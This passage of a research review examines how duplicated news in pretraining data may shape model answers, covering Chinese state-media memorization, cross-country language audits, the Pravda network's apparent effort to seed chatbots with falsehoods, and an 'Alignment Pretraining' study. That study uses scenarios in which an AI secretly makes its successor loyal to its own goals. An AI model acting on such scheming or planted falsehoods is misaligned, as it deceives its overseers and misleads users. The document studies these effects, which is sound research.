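The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did no better on common phrases from other Chinese web pages, some of which were notices that a site had reprinted an article without necessarily endorsing it. With a stricter limit of 20% of the characters, the rates for state phrases fell by about half.

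A further check suggests that official slogans are not simply easy to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, about 6% of the openings from state media phrases had only one continuation, compared with 44% of those from ordinary web phrases. The state phrases should therefore have been harder to complete by chance.

The researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to memorize, so these rates don't show how much state news the models have memorized overall. They also tested the models on a random three-sentence passage from each of the 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed. At least one model completed 37 of these passages, or 0.6%.

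Some of the 37 were messages from Xi to foreign leaders. Four of the five models could complete Xi's condolences to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire in Moscow. Xi's message to Lebanon's president after the Beirut explosion ends in nearly the same words, so the models may have learned a formula from many such messages rather than the text of one article. In that case, repetition would still be the likely cause, but across different stories.

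### Training a model on scripted news

A model could complete official slogans and still describe the government unfavourably. Waight and colleagues therefore continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies of the model on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
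- ordinary pages from CulturaX that were similar in length and shared little or no text with state media

The researchers then gave each copy the same post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were more favourable to China than those of a model without the extra pretraining.

After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?", after 64,000 examples from each set, illustrate the difference:

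| Extra training text | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary Chinese web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a "hybrid" system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The pattern was less clear for other questions. Asked whether China's local elections were fair, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered that they were and described the electoral system as multi-party. General Chinese web text evidently isn't a neutral baseline. Some of the change after training on scripts must come from Chinese text in general, so the comparison with other state-controlled news gives a better idea of what the scripts add.

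The figure of almost 80% measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were. It also includes questions that weren't about leaders. Only 45 of the questions were about individuals, nine each about Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi. The rest were about China in general, its political system, or institutions such as courts and elections.

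The experiment also differs from the training of a commercial model because the model was trained on the state news just before post-training, and recent text tends to have more influence. The researchers advise caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The effect was also weaker when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so it depends partly on what happens after pretraining. But the main result held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

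### Slant or repetition?

The scripted articles differed from the other state news in at least two ways. They contained the government's own account of events, and they probably repeated one another more. Either difference could have made the model's answers more favourable.

Waight and colleagues removed duplicates from both sets of newspaper articles before the experiment, so the model shouldn't have trained on many exact reprints. But near-copies remained. The 6,499 widely printed articles in the scripted set formed only 1,788 groups of near-copies, an average of about 3.6 each. The researchers didn't train another model on just one article from each group, which would have shown whether the near-copies mattered.

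Suppose Odile Marsh's press office writes an article praising her record, and forty newspapers print it. To test whether the copying affects how a model describes her, the useful comparison is between a model trained on all forty copies and one trained on the article once. A model trained on the copies may well describe her more warmly than a model trained on forty independent reports about her, but that wouldn't show that copying had any effect, since the independent reports contain less praise.

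The experiments described earlier give some reason to expect that official language affects models more than ordinary reprints do. Models learned to use a claim better when they saw it in varied documents than when they saw one text repeatedly. The Chinese government's phrases appear in speeches, condolences, company websites and reports on many different events. This makes them more like the thousands of varied documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant beliefs than like one agency story printed in forty newspapers. So even if official language has a strong effect in China, it wouldn't follow that wire copy has an equally strong effect elsewhere.

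### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra pretraining changed the model's answers more in Chinese than in English. It also had a strong effect in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese used in the articles. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers should also be more favourable to China's leaders in Chinese than in English.

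The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, such as whether a given leader was good or bad. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

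With a language model as the judge and a similar set of questions, the gap appeared in all four models and was wider in the larger model from each company:

| Model | Questions about China on which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The models were again more favourable in Chinese when given real users' questions. The researchers took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

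The results suggest that Chinese text isn't more favourable to all governments, because answers about the United States and Britain were not clearly more favourable in either language. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, however, so the effect isn't confined to China's leaders.

### Thirty-seven countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland, that were each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Local media should make up much of the training text in such a language. Roughly a quarter of the prompts were about leaders, and most of the rest were about institutions.

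The less free a country's press was, according to an index from Reporters Without Borders, the more often the models' local-language answers were kinder to those in power than their English answers. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local ones were slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China asked in the same languages.

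This is good evidence that something about a country's media affects a model's answers. It is weak evidence about copying, because press freedom doesn't measure how often newspapers reprint one another. At least three other explanations could account for some of the pattern:

- **Missing criticism.** A government that jails its critics makes the local training text more favourable even if no newspaper ever reprints an article. Waight and colleagues see censorship as part of the state's influence, so this explanation is compatible with their conclusion, but it needs no copies.
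- **Different writers.** Much of the English text about Turkmenistan presumably comes from foreigners, and most of the Turkmen text from people who live there. They may disagree about the president for reasons other than the press.
- **Less post-training.** If developers do less post-training in Turkmen than in English, the slant of the original corpus may show more clearly. The weaker effect after post-training in Chinese makes this plausible.

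Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Agency stories about an American president meet the first two conditions but not the third, since people worldwide write about American presidents in English. A Turkmen newspaper's praise for Turkmenistan's president competes with far less other text. Waight and colleagues also found signs of similar institutional influence outside politics, in models' answers about countries' vaccination schedules.

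### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. When the paper came out, the researchers repeated several of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how much more favourable the models were in the local language. The rerun apparently adds China to the original 37 countries. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

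*Cross-National Audit* reports that the rerun left out any question a model had refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study had judged refusals like any other answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If DeepSeek refused mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may not represent how it treats political leaders in general. For most of the newer models, the rerun also used six judge models instead of one, which should make the result depend less on any single judge's preferences.

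Messing also found that newer models completed many more of the state-media phrases. This isn't surprising, since larger models generally memorize more, but some of the increase could come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and that a match now counted wherever it appeared in the answer. The researchers applied the new matching rule to the old answers too, but those were shorter, so there were fewer places where a match could appear. Only the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment.

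Comparisons between companies suggest that training text in a given language isn't the only influence. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. Messing later compared nine models and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages. DeepSeek may have chosen different pretraining text, or it may have shaped the answers in post-training, which Chinese regulation gives it reason to do. These comparisons can't show which, but reprints on the open web probably don't explain most of the difference, because every company can collect them.

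### Politicians of the left and right

Studies of party politics can also help test whether a slant comes from pretraining or later training. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had language models write about 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, judges and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. GPT-4o mini scored the tone of each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

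Chatbots tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. Base models, which have had no post-training, leaned the same way but much less. Pretraining may create a small slant that post-training enlarges. But Rozado notes that base models often write incoherently, which makes any slant harder to detect, so their true slant could be larger than it looks.

The tone of an answer may also reflect what a politician has done. A model that writes negatively about a governor convicted of bribery isn't necessarily biased against the governor's party. Rozado measured the models' output but not their training text, so the results can't show whether the models wrote more or less favorably about the figures with the most copied coverage.

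In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three families of open models. They used two language models to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
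| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

All the sets contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the imbalance was largest in the post-training data. That fits Rozado's finding that chatbots lean further left than base models. The exact ratios are uncertain. In a test on news articles, the labelling correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may have understated the imbalance.

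Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the training text with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored the training documents as

S = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

To find the models' positions, the researchers collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements from European voting guides, varying the wording of both the statements and the instructions. The two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models already showed the pattern, so post-training can't be its only source.

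The correlation is high, but it is based on only eight issues, and the positions expressed in the pretraining corpora were very similar on those issues. It mainly shows that the models tend to favour the same policies as the corpora. It can't show which policies the models would have favoured after training on text with a different balance of views.

A model's views on policies also may not match how it describes politicians. It might support environmental protection and still describe a green politician harshly because of a scandal. All three families trained on deduplicated text, so comparing them can't show what effect the removed copies would have had. If newspapers reprint articles from one side more often, training on every copy could change the balance, but the study counted documents only in the cleaned data.

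### State media from 136 countries

News from governments other than China's also reaches web corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from state media, which they define broadly enough to include both the BBC and Russia's RT. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million, about half. Much of the repetition probably comes from repeated crawls, because FineWeb's makers removed duplicates from each snapshot separately.

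The most striking result is that outlets under government editorial control grew from 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It would be easy to conclude that government-controlled news is flooding the English web, but combining the shares gives a different picture:

| Share of all English pages in the crawls | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Government-controlled outlets | About 0.14% | About 0.18% |
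| Editorially independent outlets | About 0.22% | About 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of all English pages was only slightly higher in 2025. The larger change was that independent outlets nearly disappeared, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers from 2024 onwards. Part of the shift also comes from applying 2025 ratings to every year, because those ratings had just moved the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

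If independent outlets keep blocking crawlers, a larger share of the news that models learn from could come from controlled outlets, even if those outlets publish no more than they do now. But only about one English page in 500 comes from state media, and other kinds of journalism also cover political leaders. The risk is greater in languages with little web text. State media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and more than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state-media pages come from controlled outlets.

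For Chinese, the figure is only 0.2%, much lower than the 1.64% of documents in CulturaX that matched state-coordinated media. The two studies used different corpora and source lists, but the gap fits the finding that official wording spreads far beyond official websites. Blocking a list of state outlets would therefore miss most of that wording.

Li and colleagues didn't test whether training on these pages changes what models say about leaders. They showed that giving a model a country's state media as search results moved its answers about territorial disputes towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for state media in English, which governments mainly aim at foreigners.

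### The Pravda network

The Chinese scripts were meant for newspaper readers, and Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models with such material in the past. NewsGuard concluded, however, that the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, publishes falsehoods to influence chatbots.

But putting text on the web isn't enough to influence a model's training. Even if a crawler collects the network's pages, developers may block the network's domains, filter out its pages as low quality, or remove most of the copies when they deduplicate the data.

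Suppose 100,000 of the network's pages got through. In a collection as large as the 38.7 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers started with, they would be fewer than three in a million. They could hardly change a model's overall picture of Vladimir Putin or Volodymyr Zelenskyy, because so much else has been written about both men.

A narrow claim about a less famous person is a more realistic target, because it competes with less other text. A few thousand Pravda pages repeating one invented story about a regional politician would roughly match the number of documents Slocum and colleagues usually needed to implant a false claim, though they concentrated theirs in a separate round of training. To show that such pages had influenced a model, researchers would have to compare it with one trained without them and rule out that the chatbot was finding the story through a web search.

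## Does copied coverage distort what models say about AI risk?

Copied news could lead a model to give an outdated account of what a prominent person thinks about the dangers of AI, or to overstate or understate the chance of disaster. Because the model is itself an AI, copied news could also make it behave more like the AIs in its training text. One experiment provides good evidence that text about AI affects how a model behaves, but it varied the kind of text and not the number of copies. The idea that reprints cause any of these effects is therefore still a hypothesis.

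### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. The Associated Press sent its clients a story about the posts, which ABC News published as *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Three news searches found the agency's text at eight outlets, five in the United States and one each in Canada, India and Cambodia. Each search showed only about nine results, so eight is a minimum. The Canadian channel CP24 ran *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), whose canonical address points to a ninth outlet, BNN Bloomberg.

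Ogden Newspapers owns three of the five American outlets, so those copies may reflect one company's arrangement with the agency. The three papers still presented the story differently. The Iron Mountain Daily News in Michigan filed it under opinion as *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). The Vindicator in Ohio filed it under national news. The Altoona Mirror's headline, *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

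Other newsrooms wrote their own reports. In *Truth Social posts* (2026), published by RTL Today, Agence France-Presse led with a different post and noted that Trump has dismissed warnings about climate change despite the scientific evidence. Basu (2026) covered the posts for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

In November, Trump sounded more open to regulation. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS the dangers were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. In three searches, the Reuters text appeared at only one outlet, bdnews24 in Bangladesh, and most of the other results were stories from September. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reworded the Reuters story in *特朗普称AI风险可控，但不介意设置监管护栏* (2026), as did the Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报)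 in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026).

The table adds a warning that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in the same week as the CBS interview.

| Remark | Pages found | Different texts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: AI takeover is a "hoax" (September) | 10 | 3 |
| Trump: "I don't mind guardrails" (November) | 3 | 3 |
| Christiano: high risk of an AI takeover (November) | 4 | 4 |

These counts are rough. The Associated Press and Reuters have different clients, the Christiano figure comes from a single search, and Trump's posts surely prompted many more separate reports than the table includes. Still, the order depends on whether one counts pages or different texts, because the "hoax" remark has more than twice as many pages as Christiano's warning but fewer different texts. If cleaning software linked all the agency copies, much of the remark's lead would disappear before training.

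### Could an old remark outlast a newer one?

A model trained on text through the end of 2026 might learn Trump's September remark better than his November interview, because more pages contain the remark and pretraining doesn't give newer articles extra weight. A student who asked the model what Trump thinks about AI risk would then get "hoax" and hear nothing about the interview. The experiments on exposure make this hypothesis plausible, but they didn't test what models learn when someone changes their mind.

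Later stories can also add copies of an old remark. IT Home's rewrite of the November story ends with background from September, when Trump phoned a conference where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was speaking and called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The page therefore repeats his older position along with the newer one, whereas no September page could contain the November remark. But a page with both remarks also gives their order, which might help the model work out which is current.

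A model could give an outdated answer for reasons other than copying. If its training text ends in October 2026, it can't have learned about the November interview, however few copies of the September story it trained on. A chatbot that searches the web might find both remarks, or mostly the older one, as the three searches for the November story did.

Trump also changed his position on guardrails more than once. The day before his "hoax" posts, Duster (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that he was not against some guardrails. An Associated Press story from the same day, ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), notes that he acknowledged the need for some regulation. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. By November he again didn't mind guardrails. A person can think that AI won't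 take over the world and still want some rules for it, so a model that reported only the "hoax" remark would give an answer that is both incomplete and outdated.

Deduplication can affect which parts of such a mixed position remain. The Ohio station WCBE ran Duster's story under a headline that mentions both Trump's warning against slowing down and his openness to guardrails. Minnesota Public Radio ran the same NPR story as *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). If the cleaning software keeps one of the two pages at random, the headline that mentions guardrails may be dropped from the training data.

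### Four reports of Christiano's warning

Christiano is a pioneer of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening, in which Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them.

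One search found four outlets that covered the lectures in their own words, with different emphases, and no agency copies. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), in Newsweek, describes how an AI might play people with conflicting goals against each other. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, covers both Christiano and the host, Geoffrey Hinton.

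The experiments with invented biographies suggest that four different reports should do more than four reprints to help a model use what Christiano said. Varied coverage could also confuse it, because his estimates refer to different events:

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within three years | "High risk" | Wells |
| AI takeover in the next year | About 10% | The Next Web |
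| AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |

The 10% figure comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the 1 in 3 comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the week after the lectures. The two numbers don't conflict, because an AI that could overthrow a government might never do so. A model that learned both might still report that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a takeover within a year. Faithful reprints of one article wouldn't create this problem, since they would all give the same number for the same event.

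The headlines by Constantin, Gibbs and Field also leave out Christiano's name. They refer to an "OpenAI board member", an "expert" or only the lectures, while nearly all the headlines about the September posts name Trump. Although the articles themselves name Christiano, a model could more easily learn that experts are worried than that Christiano is.

### Who gets quoted

Reprinting a story also repeats its choice of speakers. The Associated Press story about the "hoax" posts quotes Trump at length and gives the opposing view through two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, so every outlet that ran it gave space to the same three people. The outlets that wrote their own stories about Christiano chose quotes independently.

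Fourteen pages were found that report on the "hoax" posts or Christiano's lectures, and ten of them are about Trump. If each distinct text counts once, Trump's share falls to three out of seven. A proper content analysis would record the speakers in thousands of AI stories and calculate their shares both by page and by distinct text. The difference would show how much reprinting concentrates the coverage on a few people. Separate reporting can also concentrate it, for example when thirty reporters call the same professor.

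### How likely does a model say the risks are?

A model could report Trump's and Christiano's views correctly and still misjudge how likely an AI takeover is. If it learned its estimate from how often each claim appeared in its training text, newspapers could have pushed that estimate too high by reprinting alarming stories more often than reassuring ones, or too low by reprinting mostly dismissals.

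Post-training is a simpler explanation than copied coverage for almost any answer a chatbot gives about AI risk. Developers train chatbots to handle disputed topics in particular ways, such as by presenting several views or declining to give a number. AI companies also have a direct interest in what their products say about the dangers of AI. Two chatbots built from the same pretrained model could therefore give very different estimates. Rozado's results suggest that later training can enlarge a political slant, but this may not hold for AI risk.

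Comparing a chatbot's answers with a survey of experts can't separate these explanations. Suppose the typical expert puts the chance of a takeover at 5% and a chatbot puts it at 15%. Copied news might have caused the gap. But people who think the risk is high may write about it more often, which would affect the training text even without copying. The two figures may also refer to different events, as Christiano's three estimates do.

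A better test would ask a model the same questions before and after post-training. A base model may not answer questions sensibly, but researchers can measure the probability it assigns to different sentence endings, as Churina and colleagues did with true and false answers. If the base model already assigns more probability to high estimates, post-training can't be the only cause. Researchers would still need to vary the number of copies to find out whether reprints contributed.

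### Training models on documents about AI

The strongest evidence concerns behaviour. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of deceptive or power-seeking AIs will learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when told it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, mostly web text from DCLM. The models differed in what they had learned about AI:

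- One trained on the ordinary text.
- For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main training text, which they replaced with more of the remaining text.
- Two others trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The additions made up about 1% of the training text.

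The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The added documents covered only the scenarios from articles and podcasts, so the textbook scenarios show whether the effect carried over to new situations.

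| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. The documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by only six points and did not raise it on the textbook scenarios.

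Some of the fall from 45% to 31% may reflect how the models handle multiple-choice questions. The researchers presented every scenario with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference for one position, which would pull its score towards 50%. On a separate personality test, the model trained without AI discussion gave answers closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

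The form of the documents mattered too. The researchers also tested adding long fictional stories with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest this is because stories spend many words on plot and scenery, and because the other documents closely resembled the test scenarios.

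### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried adding the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining or in a short extra stage at its end. The table gives the results for the scenarios that the documents covered, when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI.

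| Training text | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout training | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned AIs, last tenth only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned AIs, extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout training | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AIs, last tenth only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
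| Well-behaved AIs, extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Most of the benefit of the documents about well-behaved AIs remained. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was 9% to 34% in favour of the model trained on those documents throughout.

The effect of the documents about misaligned AIs depended on when the model trained on them. The finished model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one if the documents were spread throughout training, but more if they came late. Tice and colleagues speculate that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to correct. However, the model trained on the documents throughout had already become less misaligned early in the last tenth of its pretraining, while it was still training on the bad examples, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

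If developers shuffle news about dangerous AIs through the whole corpus, the "throughout" row is the closest match, and more alarming coverage might even make the chatbot better behaved. The evidence is too limited to rely on, though. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result. The post-training also focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and barely covered deception or power-seeking. Training directly against those behaviors might remove most of the differences between the models.

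The results for other companies' models also suggest that documents about AI aren't the main influence. With the same prompt, OLMo-3 7B made misaligned choices 13.6% of the time. That is almost as low as the rate for the model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AIs, although OLMo-3's developers didn't add those documents. Llama-2 7B, an older model of similar size, made misaligned choices 29.6% of the time.

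### Why this isn't evidence about copied news

The experiment shows that what a model learns about AIs can affect its own behaviour. Tice and colleagues never compared many copies of a document with one copy, so the experiment doesn't show that reprinting a story has this effect. Their software wrote about 2,800 different documents for each scenario and each kind of behaviour, including imitation news articles, research papers and film summaries. These documents resemble the varied text that implanted beliefs in other experiments much more than they resemble eight printings of an agency story.

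The documents also described exactly the behavior that the test measured. In each one, an AI faced a dilemma, chose one action and had reasons for avoiding the other. News about AI risk more often reports what people say about AI. From Christiano's prediction that AIs may take over, a model might learn something about how AIs behave, or only something about Christiano.

The results from the model trained without AI discussion also can't isolate the effect of news, because the filter removed technical papers, forum posts and science fiction too. A fair test of copying would keep all of this material and remove only the duplicate copies of news articles.

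The scale also differs greatly. One percent of 500 billion tokens is five billion, or roughly four million copies of one news story at about 1,200 tokens each. Copies of a single remark can't approach that number, even before deduplication. News about AI as a whole might reach five billion tokens, but we would then need to know how much of it is copied.

### Alarm or dismissal?

People suspect a skew in both directions. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. If he were right about the campaign, copied coverage could make models overstate AI risk.

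The polls are weak evidence for that, because Americans and Chinese people differ in much more than their exposure to one funder's messages. The Chinese government also controls the country's press, as the research on scripted news showed, so Chinese coverage of AI isn't a neutral standard. Polls measure what people think, which may differ from what models learn.

Dismissals of AI risk can spread just as easily. News agencies carry a president's posts to clients on several continents within a day, while Christiano's three-night lecture series apparently produced no agency copies. A model trained on every copy could learn more about the claim that the danger is a hoax than about the reasons for taking it seriously.

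A single story can also push a model's view of AI risk in both directions. The Associated Press story about Trump's "hoax" posts quotes Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months, and mentions recent hacks in which AI agents conspired to deceive humans. Each extra copy repeats Trump's dismissal, Amodei's warning and the description of misbehaving AIs. The copies could make a model more likely to describe Trump as dismissive without changing the model's own estimate of the risk, and they might still affect how the model acts.

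Even the dismissal may teach models to associate AI with taking over the world. Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn to associate a person with something that every training document denies. A sentence about AI taking over the world that ends by calling this a hoax still puts "AI" next to "taking over the world". It is an open question whether a model learns more from the association or the denial in such a sentence.

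### Counting each AI story once

The missing experiment would train otherwise identical models on AI-risk stories either as published or once each. It could work like this:

1. Take a large web corpus before deduplication and find the news stories about AI risk. Group the copies with text-matching software, then have people check a sample for rewrites and false matches. Remove repeated crawls of the same page, so that only real reprints remain.
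2. Build one corpus with every printing and another with only the earliest printing of each story. Fill the gaps in the second with unrelated news of the same length.
3. Build a third corpus in which separately written stories about AI risk fill the gaps. Comparing it with the first would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having more text about AI.
4. Train several models from scratch on each corpus, with different random starting points, and give them all the same post-training.
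5. Test every model before and after post-training on what named people think, how likely it rates precisely defined risks, and how it behaves.

For the first kind of test, researchers could choose a few dozen people who changed their position and measure

Δ = log p(newer position | question) − log p(older position | question)

A lower Δ means the model leans more towards the older position. If copying makes models favour older positions, Δ should be lower in the models trained on every printing, and the difference should be greatest for people whose older remark had the most extra copies. There should be no difference for people whose two remarks had equally many extra copies. Trump would be a poor choice for this test because his position changed so often within two months. To test behaviour, the researchers could reuse the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, who released their models,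 data and tests.

Tice and colleagues put the cost of one model, including post-training, at about $35,000. Five models for each of the three corpora would therefore cost about $525,000. With n models per corpus, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is

SE = σ · √(2/n)

where σ is how much the results vary between models trained on the same corpus. If σ were 3 percentage points, five models per corpus would give a standard error of about 1.9 points. The experiment could then miss an effect smaller than about 4 points. Since ordinary reprints make up such a small part of a corpus, the researchers should probably add a fourth corpus with ten times the real number of copies. If even that made no difference, the effect of ordinary reprinting would be very unlikely to matter for models of this size.

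A smaller version of the experiment would add the news stories to one finished base model in a short final stage of training, using only a tiny fraction of the computing power. But in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about misaligned AIs made the final model worse when they were added at the end and better when they were spread throughout training. A test that adds copied news only at the end could therefore show an effect in the wrong direction.
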